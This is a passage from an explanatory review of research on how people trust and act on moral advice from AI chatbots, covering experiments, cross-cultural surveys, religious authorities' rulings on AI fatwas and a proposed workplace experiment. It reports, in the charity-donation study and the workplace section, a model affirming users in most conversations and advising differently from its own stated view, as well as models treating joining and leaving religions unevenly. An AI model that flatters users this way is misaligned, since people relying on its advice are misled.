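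The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair, and 80% of participants identified it correctly in more than half of the pairs. Although participants as a group had preferred the chatbot's explanations, they were reluctant to ask a chatbot for moral advice. Their average willingness was 2.4 on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

Danica Dillion's comparison of GPT-4o with Appiah was a harder test, but it again used American raters and letters to an American newspaper. In the title of the 2024 preprint, the model "outperforms" the expert, but Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) published the final version under a more cautious title, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. Meincke and colleagues warn that some of the columns may have appeared during the period covered by GPT-4o's training data, which could therefore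 have included Appiah's answers.

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, argues that the raters were responding to style. Some of the original data fit this explanation. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students'. When participants chose from a list of possible differences between the two, 70% picked word choice and 70% picked length. Aharoni and colleagues acknowledge that such features may have helped people identify the AI's passages. They add that style and content are hard to separate because readers use word choice to work out what a writer means.

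Researchers could test whether style explains the preference for GPT-4 by having a model rewrite each student's passage without changing the reasons in it, then repeating the comparison. If the preference disappeared, style would explain it, and the same preference might not hold in other countries, where readers may like a different style.

### Before and after reading the advice

Meincke and colleagues reduced the differences in style by showing GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example. They used 20 letters that "The Ethicist" published after GPT-4's release in March 2023, to make sure the model had not seen them in training.

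In a pilot study, people who did not know the sources chose GPT-4's answer over Appiah's 57% of the time. The figure was 60% for people recruited online, 56% for academics and clergy, and 51% for business students. Only the online group's preference was statistically significant by itself. Just 11 academics and clergy made these choices, so the study is weak evidence about how experts compare the two.

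In the main experiment, 642 people recruited online each saw five of the letters. Meincke and colleagues divided them at random into three groups.

| Participants | What they saw | What they chose | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 219 | The letter only | Whether they would rather get advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT | 27.4% |
| 211 | The letter and both answers, with the sources shown | The answer that was more useful to the reader | 46.8% |
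| 212 | The letter and both answers, with the sources hidden | The answer that was more useful to the reader | 53.7% |

Algorithm aversion means preferring human advice to equally good advice from an algorithm. Participants who had read no advice strongly preferred a human expert. Meincke and colleagues interpret the rise from 27.4% to 46.8% as evidence that much of this aversion fades once people see how good the AI's advice is.

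But the question also changed between the two groups, from whom they would rather ask to which answer was more useful. Someone can find a chatbot's answer useful and still prefer to take a family problem to a person. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 19-point rise may come from the wording, which departed from their preregistered plan.

Comparing the groups that read the advice is safer, because they answered the same question about the same texts. Showing the sources lowered the share choosing AI by about 7 percentage points. Participants who knew the sources also rated Appiah's advice 0.28 points higher than GPT-4's on a seven-point scale, but the ratings did not differ significantly among those who did not know them. Aversion to AI may not fully explain these results. The labels also told participants that the other answer came from a human expert, and some may have chosen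 it out of respect for expertise.

The effect of reading the advice varied by letter. For four of the 20 letters, people who had read both answers chose the AI less often than people who had read neither. These letters concerned less emotional matters, such as moving other people's unattended things on a beach. Appiah told the readers clearly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract.

The experiment used one expert, one newspaper column and a model from 2023. Participants also had to imagine being someone who writes to a newspaper for advice, and who has therefore already decided to consult a stranger. The results are a poor guide to what people would do if they would normally ask a relative first.

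### Why people distrust machine advisers

In these studies the human and the machine gave different answers, but Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, kept the advice the same and changed only the adviser. In their first study, 1,008 people in the United Kingdom read about emergencies in which one death would save several lives. In one, people are hiding in a cellar from enemy soldiers, and someone must decide whether to smother a baby whose crying will give them away. In another, someone can redirect poisonous gas from a room with several patients to a room with one person.

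Participants gave their own opinion and then read a recommendation from either a human expert or an artificial moral advisor, an AI system that gives moral advice. The recommendation was one of two short, fixed answers, either a utilitarian one in favour of the killing or a deontological one against it.

Participants trusted the AI less than the human who gave the same advice, were less willing to trust it on other issues, and put more blame on anyone who followed it. When a killing was the means of saving the others, as with the baby, they also trusted both human and AI advisers less for recommending it. Some of this distrust came from disagreement, since people trust advisers who share their opinions. But after Myers and Everett accounted for that, participants still trusted advisers more if they refused to sacrifice anyone, in both types of emergency.

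The more participants agreed with a human adviser, the more they expected to agree with that person about other moral problems. Agreeing with the AI did not raise their expectations to the same extent, as if they thought its good advice was luck.

The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarises the project's four studies, which had more than 2,600 participants. People trusted advisers less when they put the welfare of a greater number of strangers before that of people closer to home, and they expected an AI to be more utilitarian than a person. That expectation could make AI advisers especially hard to trust where people think a son's first duty is to his parents, because a son there may expect an AI to overlook that duty before he has read its advice.

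Some people doubt that a machine can have morals. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a study of cadets who received advice from a robot or a human, one cadet wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

People seem to object less when a machine only checks whether others are keeping to a moral standard than when it makes moral decisions itself. In one experiment in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), the average preference for AI was 46.9 when the job was to check compliance and 34.5 when it was to make moral decisions. When explaining their judgements, 35% of participants in the compliance group mentioned that AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18% in the decision group.

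Zheng et al. (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, found that more religious people were more open to asking AI for moral advice. This was mainly because they were more inclined to seek moral guidance from many sources, and to a lesser extent because they saw AI as having more authority as a moral adviser.

### Measuring how far people move

Psychologists often measure uptake with the weight of advice:

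weight of advice = (revised judgement − initial judgement) / (advice − initial judgement).

Suppose the man with the dishonest brother rates how strongly he ought to tell his mother, from 0 to 100. He starts at 20, a model recommends 80, and he ends at 35. The weight of advice is (35 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.25, so he moved a quarter of the way toward the model's recommendation. A weight of 0 means he ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means he adopted it completely. If he had moved away from the advice, to 14, the weight would be −0.1.

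Suppose he had asked his uncle, who also recommended 80, and had again ended at 35. He might rate his trust in the uncle at 6 out of 7 and his trust in the model at 3, but the weight of advice would be 0.25 for both the uncle and the model. A researcher who measured only trust would expect the uncle to have more influence.

Dividing by the distance between the initial judgement and the advice lets researchers compare people who start in different places, but it makes the measure erratic when that distance is small. Someone who starts at 78, hears 80 and ends at 84 has a weight of 3. If the advice equals the initial judgement, the weight is undefined. An average weight can also hide a split between people who ignore the advice and people who adopt it completely.

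A bigger difficulty is that good moral advice is often not a number. For example, "Tell her, but give your brother a week to confess first" has no obvious place on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring how far people's answers shift, or how many people change their minds.

### Distrusting the adviser and following the advice

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, measured both how much people trusted moral advice and how much they followed it. Their first study gave 189 people in the United Kingdom six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns that it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, which supported either the selfish or the generous choice in each dilemma. Half of the participants read that the advice came from the model,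 and the other half read that it came from Frederick Shields, a fictitious adviser with a doctorate in philosophy.

On a 100-point scale, participants who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read generous advice. This effect did not differ significantly between advice attributed to the philosopher and advice attributed to the model, but the study was too small to rule out a modest difference. Participants still rated the philosopher as more reliable than the model (58 against 51 out of 100) and, when the advice was generous, as more trustworthy.

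In a second study, 490 people first chatted with GPT-4o under the name AdviceAI. Landes and colleagues had instructed it to give useful advice to some participants and useless advice to others. For example, its advice to a participant who complained about idle teammates included daily interpretive dance sessions. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the useless version at −33 and the useful one at 38. AdviceAI then appeared to give a normal answer about a dilemma that participants had already judged once, either the laptop or the sale of a used car. Across all groups, judgements changed by an average of 18.5 points out of 100, and the earlier useless advice made no significant difference.

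Participants moved an average of 22 points after selfish advice and 15 after generous advice, but selfish arguments were not necessarily more persuasive. If most participants started nearer the generous end of the scale, they had less room to move in that direction, and the weight of advice could have been the same for both.

In the third study by Landes and colleagues, good reasons made the model's recommendation no more persuasive than no reasons, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. This counts against the explanation that people move towards advice from someone they distrust because they assess the reasons for themselves. The researchers conclude that people defer to the model case by case, when its advice seems good enough. They find this worrying because a person who defers on a moral question may never come to understand it.

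By contrast, in the experiment reported in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), AI recommendations had little influence by themselves, but with reasons attached, they swayed moral judgements about as much as the opinion of a human majority did. It is therefore unclear how much the reasons matter.

There is more agreement that the source of the advice matters little. In four studies for a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff found no meaningful difference in how persuasive AI and human advice were. Participants were more likely to revise a decision if they found the advice helpful. In dilemmas about sacrificing one person for others, participants who first chose the utilitarian option were especially likely to change their minds when advised against it.

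People can also trust an adviser highly but follow little of its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to decide in advance how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and others received no advice. Participants rated the model as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 of a standard deviation. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

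The advice itself may explain this. When Maier and colleagues asked the model how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to the charity in 20 out of 20 attempts. In conversations with users, it suggested an average of only £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90. It also affirmed what the user was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. If an adviser mostly endorses what people already intend, even those who follow the advice completely will hardly change their plans. Testing whether people follow advice therefore requires advice that differs from their first answer.

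This result seems to contradict the distrust that Myers and Everett found, but any of several differences between the studies could have raised trust in the AI. Myers and Everett's human adviser was a trained expert, while Maier and colleagues' human advisers were other participants, who wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, compared with the model's 525. Only 64% of the people they advised believed that they were talking to a human. Maier and colleagues also used a newer model, and people talked to it instead of reading a description of an imaginary adviser.

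### What recurs across countries

The British findings on trust and uptake have parallels in *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), which covered 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. They still tended to adjust their moral judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological. Myers and Everett also cite a study in 22 countries that found less trust in people who give utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas, so lower trust in utilitarian advisers is not specific to AI.

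An overall result does not show that the pattern holds in every country, because a strong effect in eight countries could produce it even if there were no effect in the other four.

Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues (2023) made a more detailed comparison in *From OECD to India*. They recruited 302 people in India and 351 in countries of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states. Of the OECD participants, 73% were in Europe and 23% in North America. Participants acted as drone operators on missions to rescue people or to defend against terrorists. An AI advised them on one mission and a human expert on another. They had 30 seconds to make each decision, choosing among three options such as a 90% chance of saving two people or a 40% chance of saving ten.

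Afterwards they rated each expert on capacity trust (whether the expert was reliable and capable) and moral trust (whether the expert was sincere and ethical). The table gives the average scores implied by the study's statistical model. Higher scores mean more trust.

| | AI expert | Human expert | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity trust, India | 5.22 | 5.46 | +0.24 |
| Capacity trust, OECD | 5.66 | 5.14 | −0.52 |
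| Moral trust, India | 4.99 | 5.64 | +0.65 |
| Moral trust, OECD | 4.35 | 4.98 | +0.63 |

The OECD and Indian participants both had more moral trust in the human expert than in the AI, by almost the same margin. On competence, the OECD participants preferred the AI and the Indian participants preferred the human. Indian participants also gave both experts higher moral trust scores, but this could reflect a habit of giving generous ratings. Such a habit would raise both scores, so the margin between them is more informative.

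The Indian participants came from a different recruitment website than the OECD participants and were ten years older on average. Only 24% were women, compared with 58% of the OECD group, and 81% had studied mathematics, compared with 36%. The main differences in the results remained after adjusting for these characteristics, but adjustment cannot make people who do paid tasks online representative of India.

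According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, both groups accepted a good deal of responsibility for the outcome themselves. OECD participants were fairly unwilling to assign any to the AI adviser, its programmer or its producer, whereas Indian participants assigned a lot to all three. If this carries over to everyday advice, Indian users may be more likely than OECD users to blame the company when the advice turns out badly.

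Despite these differences in trust, participants showed little preference for following one type of expert over the other. This is consistent with the British studies, although the AI in the experiment recommended an option in a simulation and did not discuss the problem as a chatbot would. The choice also concerned risk and numbers of lives, which is a very different question from what a son owes his mother.

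### Which human the machine competes with

Whether people prefer a human adviser also depends on who the human is. Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026), in *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, asked people in China and the United States how much they trusted AI and various groups of people. In both countries, participants trusted AI less than people they were close to but more than distant ones, mainly strangers. The study measured general trust and did not test moral advice. But if the same order applies to advice, experiments that compare AI with an unknown philosopher or a fellow participant leave out the advisers people would trust more than AI, such as a mother or an old friend.

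Zhang and colleagues suggest that Chinese participants judged AI with a physical body somewhat as they would judge a person, while Americans treated AI as a tool whether or not it had a body. If so, findings about text chatbots may not apply to a talking robot in a Chinese home.

PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which a chatbot gave utilitarian or deontological answers to dilemmas with and without a risk of death. The researchers were surprised to find that a chatbot's conversational style alone does not guarantee trust.

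People may also turn to AI because they distrust the humans available to them. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which people from less corrupt regions preferred human decision-makers, while people from more corrupt countries showed a greater preference for algorithms. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) offers a similar explanation. Participants in this Spanish-language study chose an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest as their guide for each of 30 factual, emotional and moral situations, such as wanting revenge on someone.

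Widespread use of AI for moral advice in a country would be weak evidence that people there trust it more than people elsewhere do, because someone may choose a chatbot for privacy without thinking highly of it. For example, a man in a small town may ask a chatbot about his brother because the priest plays cards with the brother and his aunt cannot keep a secret.

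## AI advice within families, religious communities and chains of command

In most experiments on whether people trust and follow AI advice, each participant reads the advice and answers a question alone. In a family, a congregation or a workplace, the person who consults a chatbot may not have the authority to decide, and those who do may never see the advice.

Suppose a junior engineer at a lift maintenance company finds that her section chief signed a record of a brake test that never took place. He trained her, and everyone in the company respects him. She asks a chatbot what to do.

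The model has only her account. If she types "my boss faked a safety record", her message leaves out the years he spent teaching her. It also leaves out that he replaced the brakes a week before the missing test and believes the lift is safe, which she may not know. An older colleague would already know some of this and could ask the chief about the rest.

The answer will probably address her as "you" and list things she can do, such as copying the record and contacting the safety office. But she can't take the lift out of service herself, although the chief, the safety manager and the regulator can. To influence any of them she has to speak to someone, and then decide whether to mention the chatbot. If she used her employer's system, the company may be able to read the conversation anyway.

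### Four hypotheses about the advice

How the advice would affect such a workplace is largely conjecture, but there are reasons to expect each of four outcomes.

People may discount the advice because a machine has no recognised right to a say. In many traditions of decision-making, that right depends on age, training, kinship or office. A chatbot has none of these, and nobody can hold it to account if the advice turns out badly. The chief could say that a program that has never repaired a lift has no business judging him, and the engineer's colleagues might agree, however good the program's argument was.

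The same distance could make people defer to the chatbot. It isn't competing for the chief's job and belongs to no faction in the company. It writes fluently and can quote the safety regulations. People used to accepting a superior's word may treat it as another superior, especially if the company issued it as an official tool.

Senior people may use AI to support their own rulings. The chief could ask whether it is reasonable to replace a brake and finish the paperwork late, get a favorable answer and read it out at a meeting. To object, the engineer would then have to contradict both the chief and the AI.

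Juniors may also use a chatbot privately to bypass their seniors. Asking it spares the engineer the embarrassment of questioning her teacher's honesty to his face, and she may act on its answer by going to the regulator without speaking to him first. Models tend to agree with users, as ChatGPT-5.5 did in the charity experiment, and this tendency would help both the engineer and the chief.

Discounting and deference are opposite predictions about how much weight people give the advice. The other two hypotheses concern who uses it and whether they admit to using it. Several could therefore be true of the same workplace. For example, people might follow advice in private that they would dismiss in a meeting.

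### What models recommend when loyalty conflicts with rules

The chatbot would probably tell the engineer to report the false record. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on crimes in which the witness may know the culprit. Each of 1,296 English prompts described a fraud, burglary or assault at one of four levels of severity. The culprit was a stranger, an acquaintance (such as a colleague), a friend or a family member. The model had to answer yes or no to one of three questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, or whether the model itself would.

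On average, the models answered yes more than 90% of the time when asked what was right or what they would do. When asked what people do, they answered yes only about half the time, and these predictions depended strongly on how close the witness was to the culprit. For example, o3-mini answered that reporting a best friend for burglary was right because personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the responsibility to act, but it predicted that people would stay silent out of loyalty.

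So the models could describe why loyalty matters but gave it little weight in their own verdicts. The paper calls such a policy "culturally selective", since duties depend more on relationships in parts of South and East Asia. That may be true, but a high rate of reporting is not in itself a fault. The engineer's debt to her chief does not make the lift safer, and in any society she also has a duty to the people who ride in it.

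The figure of about half is the models' estimate, not an observation of what witnesses do. Four people checked 80 of the scenarios, and their answers correlated well with the models' predictions. However, they were asked whether the witness *should* report the crime, not whether the witness would.

The study also did not include a superior among its relationships, and its prompts offered only two choices, reporting or staying silent. But the engineer could first ask the chief about the test, urge him to correct the record himself, or get another senior to speak to him, and go to the regulator only if the lift stays in service. In a company where juniors owe their seniors a private warning first, the order of these steps may matter more than whether she reports at all. A model that respected that order could still answer yes to every question in the study.

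### Advice that appeals to a person's role

An adviser could appeal to the listener's position instead of citing a rule. Kim, Wen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Robots as Moral Advisors* with a small humanoid robot that spoke to participants on video. The 199 online workers in the United States who took part rolled a virtual die in private and were asked to report the first number. Reporting a five paid 90 cents and reporting a six paid nothing, so anyone who rolled a low-paying number had a reason to lie.

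Before the roll, the robot told some participants that cheating was morally wrong, which is deontological advice, and others that cheating would make them cheaters, which appeals to virtue. It told a third group that a good member of the online workers' community would not cheat at the others' expense, which is advice based on Confucian role ethics. A control group received no moral advice. If everyone had been honest, each number would have come up about 17% of the time.

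| Advice | Participants | Reported a five (90 cents) | Reported a six (nothing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 35% | 10% |
| Rule | 53 | 38% | 6% |
| Character | 48 | 48% | 4% |
| Role | 47 | 43% | 4% |

None of the three kinds of advice made a significant difference compared with the control group. The advice about roles did not work significantly better on people with more collectivist attitudes either, although the researchers had expected it to.

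Kim and colleagues suggest that participants may not have accepted the robot as an authority, which would fit the discounting hypothesis. But no group heard the same advice from a person, so the advice itself could have been the problem. The robot had also told all the participants, including the control group, that cheating would leave less money for the next worker, so the advice about roles added little.

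The role was also weak, since online workers seldom know one another. The lift engineer has two much stronger roles that conflict, as the chief's pupil and as someone the building's residents rely on. Telling her to be a good subordinate would not settle whether that means protecting her chief or correcting him. Kim and colleagues also point out that in a hierarchical culture, people's response to a robot may depend on whether they rank it above or below themselves, though their experiment did not test this.

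### Cadets and their advisers

Armies have some of the clearest hierarchies in Western societies. In *Robots in the moral loop*, 62 US military cadets spent three months of a course working in a simulated command centre with an assistant that gathered intelligence and helped to check targets. The assistant was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 of the cadets and a person for the other 21.

The cadets then faced a dilemma about a war, with five options. These ranged from letting all the soldiers die and all the civilians survive, killing about six million people, to letting all the civilians die and all the soldiers survive, killing about four million. Each cadet first chose without advice. The assistant then recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible, and the cadet chose again. Finally, the assistant recommended keeping civilian deaths as low as possible instead, and the cadet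 made a last choice.

After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human adviser. Of these 30 cadets, 28 changed again after the second recommendation, and 16 ended up with their original answer. About a third of all the cadets finished with a choice that protected civilians more than their original choice, and only one finished with a choice that protected them less.

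The nearly equal rates, 49% and 48%, count against a strong form of the discounting hypothesis. However, with so few cadets, the true rates could differ by 25 percentage points in either direction. The study also had no group that reconsidered the dilemma without advice, so some of the changes may have come from being asked again.

Cadets plainly said they were just following the adviser in no more than 8% of the written explanations at either stage. People may not notice or admit that they are deferring, though, and one cadet wrote of changing an answer to follow the assistant's "request".

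The cadets' explanations suggest that the adviser's standing affected what they said about the advice more than how they acted on it. Several cadets with a robot adviser doubted that a computer program could understand morality at all. One cadet with a human adviser called him an idiot, but none in that group questioned whether their adviser could understand morality.

The experiment did not include a chain of command. The adviser was an assistant with no power to give orders, and no superior reviewed the cadets' survey answers. In a real unit, a lieutenant who receives such a recommendation may have to pass it to a captain, who may already have consulted the same system. It is not yet known whether lieutenants would object more readily when the system supports them, or less readily when it supports the captain.

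### Who may answer a religious question

Religious communities often have explicit rules about who may give guidance, so their leaders have had to say what role chatbots may have. In September 2025, Dar al-Ifta, Egypt's official fatwa body, published *حكم استخدام تطبيقات الذكاء الاصطناعي (AI) في الاستفتاء* ("The ruling on using AI applications to seek a fatwa"). The person seeking the ruling said they often asked several AI applications for religious rulings on everyday matters. The Grand Mufti, Nazir Ayyad, replied that Muslims may not rely on these applications for a fatwa.

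The ruling holds that AI is permissible in itself and that whether each use is permissible depends on its purpose. It acknowledges that some applications perform certain tasks as well as human experts, but holds that no program so far has a mufti's learning and flexibility, including the ability to take account of the time, the place and the questioner's circumstances.

Other Muslim scholars and officials also limit AI's role in religious guidance. Mostafa Abdel Karim, an adviser to the Grand Mufti, said on television in July 2026 that people who wouldn't trust a non-doctor with their bodies shouldn't trust a non-specialist with their religion. He accepted AI as a research aid, according to the Egyptian news site Vetogate (2026). In Malaysia, UMK's *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas* allows scholars to use AI to organise references but never to take the mufti's role.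 An official of Indonesia's religious affairs ministry said that questions needing a ruling should still go to scholars and religious institutions, according to Layli's (2026) *Ustadz AI tidak Bisa Menjadi Rujukan Agama* ("An AI preacher cannot be a religious authority").

Their reasons differ. Dar al-Ifta mainly objects to the programs' limited ability, and its words "so far" suggest that a better program might be acceptable. Ahmad Kutty (2025), an Islamic scholar answering a reader's question, appeals to *isnad*, the chain of transmission through which reliable scholars pass down knowledge that goes back to the Prophet. A chatbot would have no place in that chain even if it answered every question correctly. His objection is the purest case of the discounting hypothesis, because better advice could not meet it.

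Leaders of other faiths have questioned both what AI can transmit and who controls it. The Hindu monk Swami Sarvapriyananda said that AI may help with information and insight but "can't actually transmit spirituality", as Anis (2026) reports in *They look like religious teachers. But they're AI — and millions are listening*. In his encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV warns that making AI more moral is not enough if only a few people determine what that morality is, according to the Catholic Herald's *Pope invokes justice to combat 'anti-human vision' in AI encyclical* (2026). Few users could name the people who chose a chatbot's principles, whereas a Catholic knows which bishop issued a directive and on what authority.

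These statements show what religious leaders want believers to do, and the leaders have an interest in keeping their own role. Believers may act differently. Dar al-Ifta's questioner had bypassed the muftis many times, but still recognised their authority enough to ask one whether this was allowed. AI-made religious teachers attract large audiences, which suggests that not everyone dismisses them, but people can watch a video without following its teaching. As reported earlier, more religious people were also more open to asking AI for moral advice.

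Religious institutions are also exploring AI for their own work. *The Reality of Fatwa in the United States* (Abouseif, 2025) was written for a Cairo conference of fatwa bodies, and the conference had a track on AI in institutional fatwa work. If a mufti uses AI to find and summarise texts, the questioner receives an answer with the mufti's full authority and cannot tell how much the software shaped it. AI might influence believers more in this way than through chatbots that their scholars reject, though this is also conjecture.

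Some developers have built chatbots for a single faith. *Is AI really neutral about religion?* (Brown, 2026) describes hyder.ai, which Raza Merchant based on Shia sources and scholarship. Merchant told Brown that the chatbot is meant to state when rulings differ and which scholar holds which position. For a Twelver Shia who follows one senior scholar's rulings, the right answer depends on who that scholar is, so the chatbot needs that information before it can help. Christopher Helland, a Canadian sociologist of religion, raised with Brown the question of how far the group that trains such a model shapes the way its users understand their own faith.

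### How models treat faith in ordinary advice

A chatbot can also bypass religious leaders by never mentioning them. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, asked 27 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 150 questions about matters such as grief, infidelity and lying to friends. The questions did not mention religion. Another model checked each answer for references to a religion, a religious practice such as prayer, or a religious leader, and found them in only about 8% of answers on average.

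The researchers asked 1,125 US adults whether they expected answers to a larger set of 343 questions to refer to religion. Respondents typically gave a rating of about 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, which meant "maybe". More religious people expected such references more often. Across the questions, people's expectations correlated weakly with the models' behaviour, at 0.26.

The 8% figure exaggerates the gap, because Wingate and colleagues kept only the 150 questions with the greatest mismatch between the models and the survey. One was "How old is the universe?", and many believers would presumably accept a number as a complete answer. The scoring may also have missed some religious references. When someone asked what to do after a year of mistakes, GPT-5.4 suggested talking to a therapist, counsellor, "spiritual advisor" or mentor, but the answer still counted as containing no religion.

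When a decision involves other people, the most important part of a model's advice is whom it tells the user to consult. In informal trials before the main study, Wingate and colleagues noticed that models often suggested a friend, teacher or coach but rarely a pastor, priest or imam. If that is typical, a user who would normally take a marriage problem to an imam might bypass him without meaning to. The study didn't follow any users, so it can't show whether this happens.

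Models also respond unevenly when someone considers changing religion. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, had a simulated user tell 20 models of having belonged to one religion for life and now feeling drawn to another. They covered 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics, which gives 14 × 13 = 182 possible moves. GPT-5.4 rated each reply from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging), and its ratings were close to those of six people who checked a sample. The researchers measured each model's unevenness with

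asymmetry = (|J₁ − L₁| + |J₂ − L₂| + … + |J₁₄ − L₁₄|) / 14,

where each J is the average rating for joining a religion and each L is the average for leaving it. If a model averages 5 for joining Catholicism and 3 for leaving it, Catholicism adds 2 to the sum. If it averages 5 for both, Catholicism adds nothing, because the model encourages people equally in either direction.

All 20 models showed some asymmetry, and Grok 4.20 showed the most. On average, the models were more encouraging about joining Catholicism, Sikhism or the Bahá'í faith than about leaving, and the reverse was true of atheism, agnosticism and the Jehovah's Witnesses. Claude models tended to discourage changing religion in general, while the other models tended to encourage it.

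Israelsen and colleagues do not call every asymmetry a bias, since some religions do not accept converts and membership in others is more demanding. These differences do not easily justify the result for Jehovah's Witnesses. Members may cut off contact with relatives who leave, so a decision to leave calls for particular care. The simulated user did not mention a spouse, parents or a congregation, which an elder in many families would ask about first. The models answered without this information, and their answers might change if the user supplied it.

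### An experiment that could decide between the hypotheses

The evidence on discounting and deference comes from people who answered alone. None of these studies included a senior and a junior reaching a decision together, so the claims that seniors use AI to support their rulings and that juniors use it to get round them are still conjectures.

A better test would recruit pairs of colleagues in which one is the other's boss in real life, and have them run a simulated lift company. Both would learn that the senior colleague had signed the record of a brake test that never took place. Some pairs would receive no advice. The others would receive the same written advice: stop the lift today, speak to the person who signed and let him correct the record, and go to the safety office if he refuses. The researchers would randomly attribute the advice to a chatbot or an outside engineer, and would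 show it to both colleagues, only the junior one, or only the senior one.

Each person would give a private judgement before and after the advice. The researchers would also record what the two said to each other and what they decided. The junior could write to the safety office without the senior's knowledge. In another version, the advice would be plainly bad, such as to leave the lift in service until its next annual inspection.

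| Hypothesis | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| People discount a machine's advice | When both have seen the advice, pairs follow it less often if it seems to come from a chatbot than from an engineer |
| People defer to it | Pairs follow the chatbot at least as often as the engineer, even when its advice is bad |
| Seniors use it to support their rulings | Seniors who alone have seen the chatbot's advice quote the parts that suit them, hide the rest and meet fewer objections |
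| Juniors use it to get round seniors | Juniors who alone have seen the chatbot's advice write secretly to the safety office more often than those with no advice or with the engineer's |

Because the advice recommends speaking to the senior first, juniors who went behind the senior's back could not simply be following it.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that 50% of pairs follow the engineer and 40% follow the chatbot. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference, the number of pairs needed in each group is about

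(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 384,

so this comparison alone would take 768 pairs. The seniors must also never learn their juniors' private answers, which could damage real careers.

To test whether decision traditions matter, researchers could run the experiment in several countries and ask participants beforehand who in their workplace may raise such a problem, whom they must tell first and who decides. Nationality would be a poor substitute for these answers, since a hospital and a software company in the same city may have very different rules. If people discount a chatbot because it has no standing, they should do so most in workplaces where only people of a certain rank may question a signature.

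## Whether moral evaluations should be adapted to culture, and how

Rules about who may question a superior differ between workplaces and between families. In the earlier example, a woman asks a chatbot whether she may take a job in another city against her father's wishes, and most people in her country would say no. A developer testing the chatbot in that country has to decide whether to score "obey your father" as right, wrong, or one of several acceptable answers.

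Few people would object to setting test cases in the places where users live, or to checking that a model knows local law and custom, such as whether landlords there will rent to an unmarried woman. People do disagree about whether the same advice in the same situation should pass in one country and fail in another.

### Reasons to adapt

One reason to adapt moral evaluations to culture is that useful advice depends on local circumstances. If the father controls the family's land, the daughter needs to know what could happen if she defies him. If an aunt usually settles such quarrels, a good answer mentions the aunt. But this is a stronger reason to test knowledge of local circumstances than to adopt local moral judgments, because the daughter can learn what could happen if she refuses without being told that refusing is wrong.

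Respect for people who hold different moral views is a better reason to vary a test's verdicts by culture. People who think that grown children owe their parents obedience often have arguments for it. The parents may have made sacrifices for years to pay for their children's schooling, and where there are no pensions they may depend on their children. Marking this view as an error dismisses it without answering those arguments.

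A popular model also risks imposing norms on people who never agreed to them, because it advises millions of people and so has far more influence than any one person giving advice. In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov make this point about driverless cars. Human drivers put different people at risk more or less at random, whereas a system that always favours its passengers would systematically put pedestrians at greater risk. They argue that AI used at that scale becomes a form of governance and has to meet the same standards as other forms of governance.

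Schuster and Kilov distinguish two reasons to accept a decision as legitimate despite disagreeing with it. One is expertise, as when passengers defer to a pilot. The other is a fair procedure, as when voters accept an election their candidate lost. A test whose standard comes from the people it affects might give them the second kind of reason, though Schuster and Kilov doubt that merely asking the public for input is enough.

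### What a majority cannot settle

A majority's belief does not make an act right. If it did, every reformer would be wrong until the reform became popular, including the Indian women who campaigned against councils that punish couples for marrying against custom.

A majority might still be evidence of what is right. The eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet proved that if voters judge independently and each is more likely right than wrong, a large majority is very likely right. If 101 voters each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but this falls to about 2% if each has only a 40% chance.

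On a disputed moral question, nobody can show which of these cases applies, and people brought up in one tradition do not judge independently. Schuster and Kilov accept that crowds can train a system to recognise faces, but deny that this extends to moral controversies. Consulting experts does not solve the problem either, because there is no check that can settle a disagreement between two ethicists the way a biopsy can settle one between two dermatologists about a mole.

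Adapting to a culture can also favour its powerful members. If a developer surveyed only the advice of the Druze women in Wainryb's research, and not their complaints, the resulting chatbot would repeat a father's ruling to his daughter.

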